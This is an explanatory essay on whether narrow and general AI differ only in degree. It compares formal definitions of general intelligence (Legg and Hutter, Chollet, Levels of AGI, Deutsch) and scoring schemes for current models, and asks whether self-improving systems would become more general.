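# Narrow and general AI as a continuum, and whether self-improving systems would move along it

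## What narrow, general and self-improving AI mean

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is software that performs well on one task, or a small family of tasks, but cannot apply that skill to others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches a typical or well-educated human across most cognitive tasks, although definitions differ and some require expert-level performance. Many systems fall between the two. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better AI. Writers on AI have long treated self-improvement as a route to general intelligence, or general intelligence as what would trigger self-improvement.

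### A chess engine, AlphaFold and an agent

IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, chose its moves by search. It generated millions of possible continuations, scored the resulting positions with a formula that IBM's engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters, and played the move with the best score. It learned almost nothing from playing; the engineers adjusted it between games. Newer engines such as Stockfish learn their scoring formula from examples and would beat any human. They still cannot play draughts, and users cannot ask them why a move is good.

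AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding one such shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold learned to make these predictions by training on a public archive of shapes that biologists had worked out over decades, and it then gave good predictions for proteins outside the archive. But it stopped learning when the training ended, and it had learned only about molecules, so it cannot read a paper about a protein it has modelled.

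Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. It is a language model, a neural network that takes in and produces text. People mostly use it as an agent, which can also run programs, open files and search the web in pursuit of a goal. "Agent" has no settled definition; Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI stresses independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own steps and use of tools. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gave the model tasks from unrelated fields. It turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games, without public instructions, after reading the code of the two apps that control the device. It devised a business that would alert equipment sales reps to upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. It also rebuilt,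 as a website, a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941.

An agent can learn within a job, as the keyboard example shows. But its underlying model ordinarily doesn't change after training, so what the agent learns lasts only in saved files or notes. It is harder to say what an agent cannot do at all than it is for the other two systems. It has no body, although it can control a robot through software. Its other failures are mostly poor-quality work. According to Mollick, the first version of the Auden site was accurate but joyless, and Fable did not notice the problem until he complained.

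These systems differ in three separate respects: breadth, depth and the ability to learn. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks that a system can do or learn to do. Depth is how well it does any one of them. Deep Blue had great depth but almost no breadth. The agent can do a wide range of tasks, but its depth is uneven, which researchers call jaggedness. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system, learned to play Go at a superhuman level in days, starting from only the rules, but it remained a Go program. Cyc attempts breadth with very little learning. Since the 1980s, the project has paid people to type common-sense knowledge into a computer as logical statements.

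Narrow and broad systems are also hard to separate because a broad system can use narrow ones as tools. An agent that plays mediocre chess can download a chess engine and run it. In a similar example from biology, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that, in just under four weeks, rewrote more than 30 specialised models for predicting and designing biomolecules and made them about four times faster on average.

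### Where the words came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilise relations between military powers. He defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, that acquires general knowledge and reasons with it, and that could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. The test was whether a system could do jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, and it did not have to be conscious or imitate the brain. He also expected real systems to resemble people only roughly and to develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence", an idea close to what people now call jaggedness. Gubrud also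 linked generality to self-improvement, as he thought it likely that AI with human-level general knowledge and reasoning could work as an engineer on its own successors.

Few people noticed the term when it was first coined. It spread from a second, independent coinage, which Goertzel (2011) recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel disliked the implication that all other AI was weak, since Deep Blue was strong at chess. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong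 AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel and Pennachin used Legg's phrase as the title of their book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006).

The term "narrow AI" has a different origin. Goertzel (2007) believed that he had picked it up from one of Kurzweil's books. Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2006 volume, used it for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem-proving. The chapter contrasted these with software that solves varied problems in varied domains and governs itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", though most later definitions leave out feelings.

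The terms "narrow" and "general" AI were part of a dispute about how to do AI research from the start. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that "AGI" appealed to people who thought that projects like Deep Blue had lost sight of the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard the term as a pejorative for everybody else's work. Goertzel held that narrow programs had not led towards general AI, whereas Bryson observes that narrow goals such as game-playing later helped to advance machine intelligence. Language models support Bryson's view, at least in part, because the first stage of their training is a single narrow task, predicting the next piece of text, and it produces broad abilities.

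Yet the people who popularised the term AGI saw generality as a matter of degree. Goertzel wrote that "general" was a problematic word because every real system will be better at some problems than others, though some systems are more general than others. Mathematicians had described a totally general intelligence, but it would need more computing power than the physical universe contains. AGI lay somewhere between that and Deep Blue. Pennachin and Goertzel placed humans in between as well, because so much of human intelligence is specialised for particular jobs like vision, movement and social life.

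### Training, benchmarks and scaffolds

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights automatically, in tiny steps, so that the outputs improve by some measure. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, and it accounts for much of the cost of a leading model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and better methods raise it without new chips.

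Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark measures depth on one kind of task, so measuring breadth requires many. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and also computes versions for single fields. Models can rank differently in a single field than they do overall. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

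A benchmark score for an agent also depends on its scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model. The same model can do much better with a good scaffold than with a poor one. When an agent improves, it matters whether the improvement came from a better model or a better scaffold.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and training shifts the weights to make such attempts more likely. This works most easily on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly. The clearest example is mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took human readers months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500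 intermediate theorems, and nobody has to read it to know that the steps are valid. No comparable program can judge whether a website about poetry is joyless. This difference in what a computer can score is probably one source of jaggedness.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for at least three processes, and the evidence for one does not automatically carry over to another.

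A system can edit its own code. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are agents that write and revise software, and a developer can have such an agent edit the code of its own scaffold. It might add a tool, rewrite a prompt or insert a step that checks answers before submitting them. The weights stay the same, so any gains come from using the same model better.

A model can also train on its own output, which changes its weights. AlphaGo Zero is the standard example. As Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts, it used no human games, played itself millions of times, and defeated the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best human players. The rules of Go determined who had won each game, so the system always had reliable feedback, but it gained skill only at Go. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks applies much the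 same method to language models, with a proof checker or software tests in place of the rules.

In another process, AI does the research behind its successor. It proposes changes to the training method, writes the code, runs the experiments and reads the results, producing a new model, possibly of a different design. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the current stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". People still chose the goals and decided what counted as progress. This is the process with a full feedback loop, in which better AI raises the rate at which AI improves. Some AI work on AI doesn't close the loop. For example, Claude's faster protein models help biologists but do little to build the next Claude.

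The idea of self-improving AI predates any system that could attempt it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

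### AI in December 2026, and two questions

The strongest public models now work for days on loosely specified problems, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes one agent coordinating more than a thousand others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before its release, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and formalised Fermat's Last Theorem again, this time in 30 hours. It scores 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, up from 17.9 for Fable 5.1. Mollick defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, including the two at the top of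 Epoch's index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Such a system is not narrow in the way that Deep Blue was, but by most definitions it is not yet general either. Is the difference between narrow and general AI one of degree, so that systems can move gradually from one to the other, or does general intelligence require something that today's systems lack entirely?

The other question is whether self-improvement would make a system more general. AI research is itself a task, and much of it produces numbers that a computer can check. A system might become very good at this research and improve little at anything else, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. Or the resulting models might be better at nearly everything, because a more efficient training method can work as readily for law or biology as for programming.

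## Definitions that make generality a matter of degree

Whether narrow and general AI differ only in degree depends partly on what generality is. If it is a quantity, a system can lie anywhere between a chess engine and a human, and "AGI" refers to a range of values. Researchers have proposed two well-known mathematical definitions of this kind, as well as simpler grading schemes. Among critics of the idea, the physicist David Deutsch holds that general intelligence rests on an ability that a system either has or lacks, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun and his co-authors hold that nothing, including humans, is really general.

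### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter reduced some 70 definitions of intelligence to one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) expresses this definition as a formula.

In Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is whatever supplies the observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. A more intelligent player would also keep count of the results, notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose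 probabilities a computer could calculate, and cap the total reward available in each at 1.

There are infinitely many such environments, so the formula cannot weight them equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight. They write K for the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes an environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is usually the one to prefer. An intelligent agent should reason this way about its surroundings, so a fair test should on average reward it for doing so. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is:

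Υ = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.

Suppose there were only three environments, with K equal to 3, 5 and 8. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256.

| Agent | Reward at K = 3 | Reward at K = 5 | Reward at K = 8 | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.096 |
| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 |
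| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The generalist has a much higher Υ than the agent that has mastered only the most complex environment, but a lower Υ than the agent that has mastered only the simplest one, which it could match only by scoring 0.78 in every environment. Υ therefore measures both breadth and success at simple tasks. The effect is weaker with the full infinite set of environments, because a specialist in one simple environment would fail in many other simple ones.

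Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. Chess takes many bits to describe, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learning program that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table. Nine times in ten, the program repeats the action that has worked best in its current situation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose every game of chess, but Legg and Hutter rank it above Deep Blue because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. They also doubt that humans would score especially highly. Much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory input, and some learning algorithms might do better across all computable environments.

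The weights depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language alters K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Mathematicians usually treat that difference as negligible, but here a few bits matter a great deal. If another language described the most complex environment above in three bits and the simplest in eight, the two specialists would swap scores. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change in this way. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple, but they had no complete solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to measure intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but objects to the weighting and rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula.

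Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating Υ by generating random programs, running the agent in the environments those programs describe, and weighting each score by the program's length. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

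### AIXI and the case for a continuum

Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. Its rough standard for comparison is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues do not think the exact thresholds matter much, because Υ is a continuous score and both terms mark regions on it.

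Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is at the top of the scale. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and assigns simpler environments higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then works through the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because learning about the environment can increase later reward. Some agents will outperform AIXI in particular environments, but none can have a higher Υ.

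AIXI cannot run on any computer because, like K, it is uncomputable. But algorithms can approximate it, and these are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues take this to suggest that intelligence can rise continuously, given the right algorithms. They add that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains, so the guarantee has had little practical use.

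The continuum that Genewein and colleagues describe is weak evidence about how AI will develop. A continuous scale has values between any two points, but real systems need not move through those values smoothly. Temperature is continuous, for example, yet ice melts at a particular point. A single total score also hides how a system's abilities vary across tasks. Genewein and colleagues accept that progress on actual tasks may be jagged, and they do not use the score literally. They also point out that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with the whole procedure that trains a language model, not with the finished model. Their continuum is best read as a way of talking about intelligence that is based on a precise mathematical ideal.

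### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that most AI research measures skill at tasks, which shows little about a machine's intelligence. Developers can raise a program's skill by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores past situations in a table and responds to a new one by looking up the nearest match. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game but would have almost no ability to cope with situations unlike those examples.

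Chollet's alternative is to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving aside how much people value each task, a task contributes to a system's intelligence roughly as follows:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The last three terms are amounts of information, all measured relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are how much of that solution the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution remains to be worked out, given the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly. If the test is just like the practice, this difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

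Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.8, starting with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.3 units of experience, so it scores 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2. The other needs 1.5 units, so it scores 0.8 ÷ 1.6, or 0.5. By this definition, the first is four times as intelligent despite their equal skill. Experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner may need to see the same information repeatedly, and Chollet counts it each time until the system has absorbed it.

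The full definition averages this quantity over a chosen set of tasks. Chollet therefore treats general intelligence as a matter of degree. It varies with how wide the set of tasks is, how hard the tasks are to generalise to, and how efficiently the system learns them.

Chollet also describes four levels of generalisation. The lowest covers programs that face no uncertainty, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by checking every position. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, as when an image classifier labels cats and dogs in photographs it has not seen. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the developers did not foresee. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can enter a strange kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract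 features with earlier ones. Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the range of things humans do.

In 2019 Chollet placed deep learning, the method behind today's language models, at the local level of generalization, and doubted that even the most advanced systems had reached the broad level. That assessment is now out of date. Mollick watched an agent turn an undocumented keyboard, which the agent's developers had presumably never considered, into a games console. Chollet had allowed that a system might handle situations its developers had not foreseen, but he insisted that high scores alone could not demonstrate this. Researchers would also have to account for the system's prior knowledge and how much it had practised.

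Chollet's definition also has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet presents his definition as a useful guide for research and says other definitions may be equally valid.

### A giant table of answers

Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. An impossibly large table containing the best response to every situation in the three toy environments above would have a Υ of 0.160, the highest possible there. A learner that starts with almost no knowledge, works out each environment from a few examples, and averages 0.6 would have a Υ of 0.096. Legg and Hutter's definition therefore ranks the table higher, while Chollet's ranks the learner higher because it acquires its skill from so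 little knowledge and so few examples.

Chollet's formula reverses the result. The table scores close to zero because it already contains every solution, which leaves nothing to generalise. The learner gets a positive score in any environment where it has to go beyond its practice examples. Philosophers had raised the table case as an objection to all tests of outward behaviour. Legg and Hutter considered it and accepted the consequence. They do not care whether a machine that succeeds across a huge range of environments uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

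The definitions are closer on learning speed than this example suggests. An agent that learns slowly collects less reward, so quick learning raises its Υ. But Υ fully counts knowledge the agent starts with, while Chollet's formula discounts it. If a self-improving system generated vast amounts of practice material for its successor on thousands of tasks, the successor could do more things and its Υ would probably rise, but by Chollet's measure it might be no more intelligent than its predecessor.

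### Levels of AGI

Most people who classify AI systems use neither formula. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler scheme, modelled on the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars. It separates performance from generality. Performance is how well a system does tasks compared with people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

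| Level | Performance | Narrow systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | No AI involved | |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

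The placements of narrow systems come from a version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Each performance level has one entry for narrow systems, which handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and another for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as "Competent AGI", the level that requires median skilled performance on most tasks.

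Unlike a single score, the scheme can show that Stockfish is far better at chess than any language model and still far less general. But it has several grades of performance and only two of breadth, so AlphaFold and a program that only identifies spam are in the same breadth class as an assistant that handles every aspect of a company's accounts.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead divide generality into five grades, which allows for systems that cover several related tasks, or a whole field, without approaching human breadth. They also caution that to transform society, a technology must not only be general but keep improving, spread throughout the economy and give rise to further inventions.

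Even five grades simplify Morris and colleagues' definition, because a system's breadth depends on the performance threshold. A system tested on 100 tasks might match the median skilled adult on 80 of them, reach the 90th percentile on 40 and beat everyone on 15. Its breadth would then be 80, 40 or 15 tasks, depending on the threshold. A graph of breadth against performance would show all three figures and how uneven the system's abilities are. A rating such as "Competent AGI" is based on only one point on that graph and depends on whether the breadth at that point counts as "most tasks".

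Definitions can also disagree about the same system. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence supported the claim under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on levels of capability, profiles of human mental abilities or learning efficiency. Under an economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, so the results are illustrative, but they show why more test results will not end the argument. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind has since proposed a taxonomy of human mental abilities for tracking AI, arguing that existing tests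 do not cover all of human cognition.

### The case for a sharp line

David Deutsch rejects the idea that AI can approach general intelligence gradually. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are distinctive because they can create explanations, which are accounts of what exists, how it behaves and why. He compares this ability to inventions that suddenly acquired unlimited reach. Roman numerals become unwieldy for large numbers and eventually need new symbols, but ten digits whose value depends on position can express any whole number. Similarly, a calculating machine becomes universal all at once, when it has a few suitable basic operations that let it run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.

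Deutsch thinks human thought made the same kind of jump. A person may be too slow or forgetful to work out a particular explanation, but paper and computers can make up for that, and no explanation is beyond people in principle. On this view, a program that gains one skill after another is not getting closer to general intelligence, just as a longer list of Roman numerals does not get closer to positional notation. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch added that no test of behaviour alone could identify a general intelligence, and that researchers would first need a philosophical theory of how minds create explanations.

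The examples show that a small change can produce an enormous increase in reach, and both Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's allow for this. A system's score could rise slowly for years, jump when it acquired some crucial ability, and then rise slowly again. The weak point is the claim that systems below the line make no relevant progress. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that certain equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and faster methods of multiplying matrices, both produced with AI. If such work involves creating explanations, then AI systems either have crossed Deutsch's line or have part of an ability that is supposed to be all-or-nothing. If it does not, a system can make major discoveries without crossing the line, so the line is a poor guide to what AI can do.

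Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argues that a brain is general because, like a universal computer, it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. In his view, it can be general without performing well in every possible environment. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) report this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* as a reply to their own view, which Hassabis says confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence.

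Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good reply. A further difficulty is that the ability to run any program is common. Apart from the limits of finite memory, the IBM computer inside Deep Blue could run any program, and so can a phone. But Deep Blue had no way to learn new tasks. A program that tried every possible solution could eventually learn a great deal, but learning anything interesting would take it longer than the age of the universe. Brains are remarkable for how much they learn in a few decades, which is a matter of degree.

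### The claim that humans are specialists too

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue that humans are not general and only think they are because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Evolution equipped humans to survive in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program can beat him. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

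Chollet gives more precise evidence that human intelligence is not fully general. When people try to draw the shortest route through a small set of dots, they come close to the best answer with little effort. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining dot. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, struggle in three and are effectively helpless in four. These gaps seem to reflect a brain that evolved to find its way around on the ground.

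Chollet draws a different conclusion by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. Even a very fit person could not survive on Venus or in most of the rest of the universe. People can still swim, climb Everest and play basketball, none of which shaped their evolution. Fitness remains a useful word, and some people are fitter than others. Many ordinary qualities, such as the height of buildings, have limits and vary by degree. Describing human intelligence as general "in a limited sense" is therefore not the contradiction that Goldfeder and colleagues say it is.

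Their own proposal also relies on a scale of generality. They want researchers to pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and could also do tasks that humans can't. They would judge progress by the range of tasks a system can learn, which is its breadth, and by how quickly it learns new ones, which is close to what Chollet measures. They have shown that humans are a poor choice for the top of the scale.

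Their table of AGI definitions, which gives the faults they find in each, contains a misattribution. It lists "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" twice, crediting Morris and colleagues in one row and OpenAI in another. The definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter. They call it inconsistent under Morris and colleagues' name, because it covers only some tasks, and impossible to assess under OpenAI's. The first criticism does not apply to the scheme that Morris and colleagues actually proposed, which counts cognitive tasks whether or not anyone would pay for them.

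### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise as the finding that no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem. The best-known version, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997, holds only under certain assumptions.

The theorem concerns a search for good values of an unknown function. There are finitely many points to check and finitely many possible values, and the searcher never checks the same point twice. Any two search methods that check the same number of points have the same probability of finding any given sequence of values, averaged over every possible function with equal weight on each. So no method is better than random search on average, as long as performance depends only on the values found.

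For example, three closed boxes in a row may each contain a prize or be empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. However a player chooses two boxes to open, they will find at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. Skill doesn't help, because seeing inside one box gives the player no information about the others.

When the problems have a pattern, there is a best strategy. Suppose the player knows that every box to the right of a prize also contains one. Only four arrangements remain: no prizes, one on the right, two on the right, or three. A player who opens the right-hand box first finds a prize immediately in three of the four, while a player who starts on the left does so in only one.

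The theorem's equal weighting excludes such patterns. Most of the functions it averages over are noise, which can't be described much more briefly than by listing every value. Legg and Hutter had already answered the objection on these grounds. Their measure gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem does not apply to it. Chollet likewise notes that the tasks in our universe, with its particular laws of physics, are far from an equal sample of all possible problems.

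The theorem shows that every successful learner depends on some assumption about the problems it will face. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues' milder claim that human intelligence must be adapted to something. The theorem does not show that a general learner is impossible or that specialists must beat generalists, because a specialised method does no better than a general one when averaged over all functions, and neither beats guessing.

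A second argument does not need the theorem. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task falls to zero, so a specialist that concentrates its energy will do better. This argument would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately, but what a system learns for one task can help with another. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in physics, accounting and cookery. How far a limited system can spread its abilities depends on how much its tasks have in common, which researchers have to find out by experiment. The same overlap would determine how far an AI system that became better at AI research would improve at other things.

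Generality still depends on the choice of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a system's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within stated limits on time, memory and other resources. Majumdar argues that without these details, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer qualify as AGI.

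That result is a bigger problem for definitions with a sharp threshold than for those that use a scale. Suppose AGI requires success on 90 per cent of tasks, and a system succeeds on 90.5 per cent. Replacing one task in a hundred with one it cannot do lowers its success rate to about 89.6 per cent, so it no longer qualifies, even though the system is the same and its score has barely changed. In general, if performance on each task is scored from 0 to 1, replacing one per cent of the task mix can change the average by at most 0.01.

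Majumdar also proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. He concludes that a self-improving AI could not rely on certifying its own generality. It could still improve without that certification, because it could test its successor on a large sample of tasks and estimate whether the score had gone up, as developers do now, although the estimate would be only as good as the sample.

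## How general current systems measure

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its sample of tasks from psychology. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed this classification over more than a century by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow it in some form.

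### Ten abilities at ten points each

The theory groups narrow skills, such as remembering a short list of words, under broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, leaving out physical skills, and gave each 10 points, so that AGI would score 100. They weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete.

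| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
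| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 10 of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories, which includes following a user's preferences over time without reminders. This is unsurprising because ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights.

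Both profiles are now out of date. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. A current model would therefore probably earn more than 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning. Its memory score is harder to guess, because agents now keep notes in files, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the ability itself, not workarounds for its absence.

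When the scores are added up, a high score in one ability can make up for a low score in another. Other ways of combining the scores allow less of this. GPT-5's median, the midpoint of its ten scores in order, is 50 out of 100. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes the result zero.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines a family of averages. Each one raises every score to a power p, averages the results and then reverses the power. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and lowering it gives weak scores more influence. At 0 the result is the geometric mean, and at −1 a very weak score dominates the average. The final figure is the average over all values of p from −1 to 1.

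| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 27 | 57 |
| Median | 25 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's combined score | 7 | 24 |

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for an earlier profile of GPT-5 that totalled 58. The mean is not 0 because Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. On the profile above, replacing the zero with one-millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 15, while one per cent gives 39. The tests are far too coarse to tell those two values apart. The combined score depends less on this choice, but a zero still lowers it sharply. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth would score 90 by addition and less than 40 by Fourati's method.

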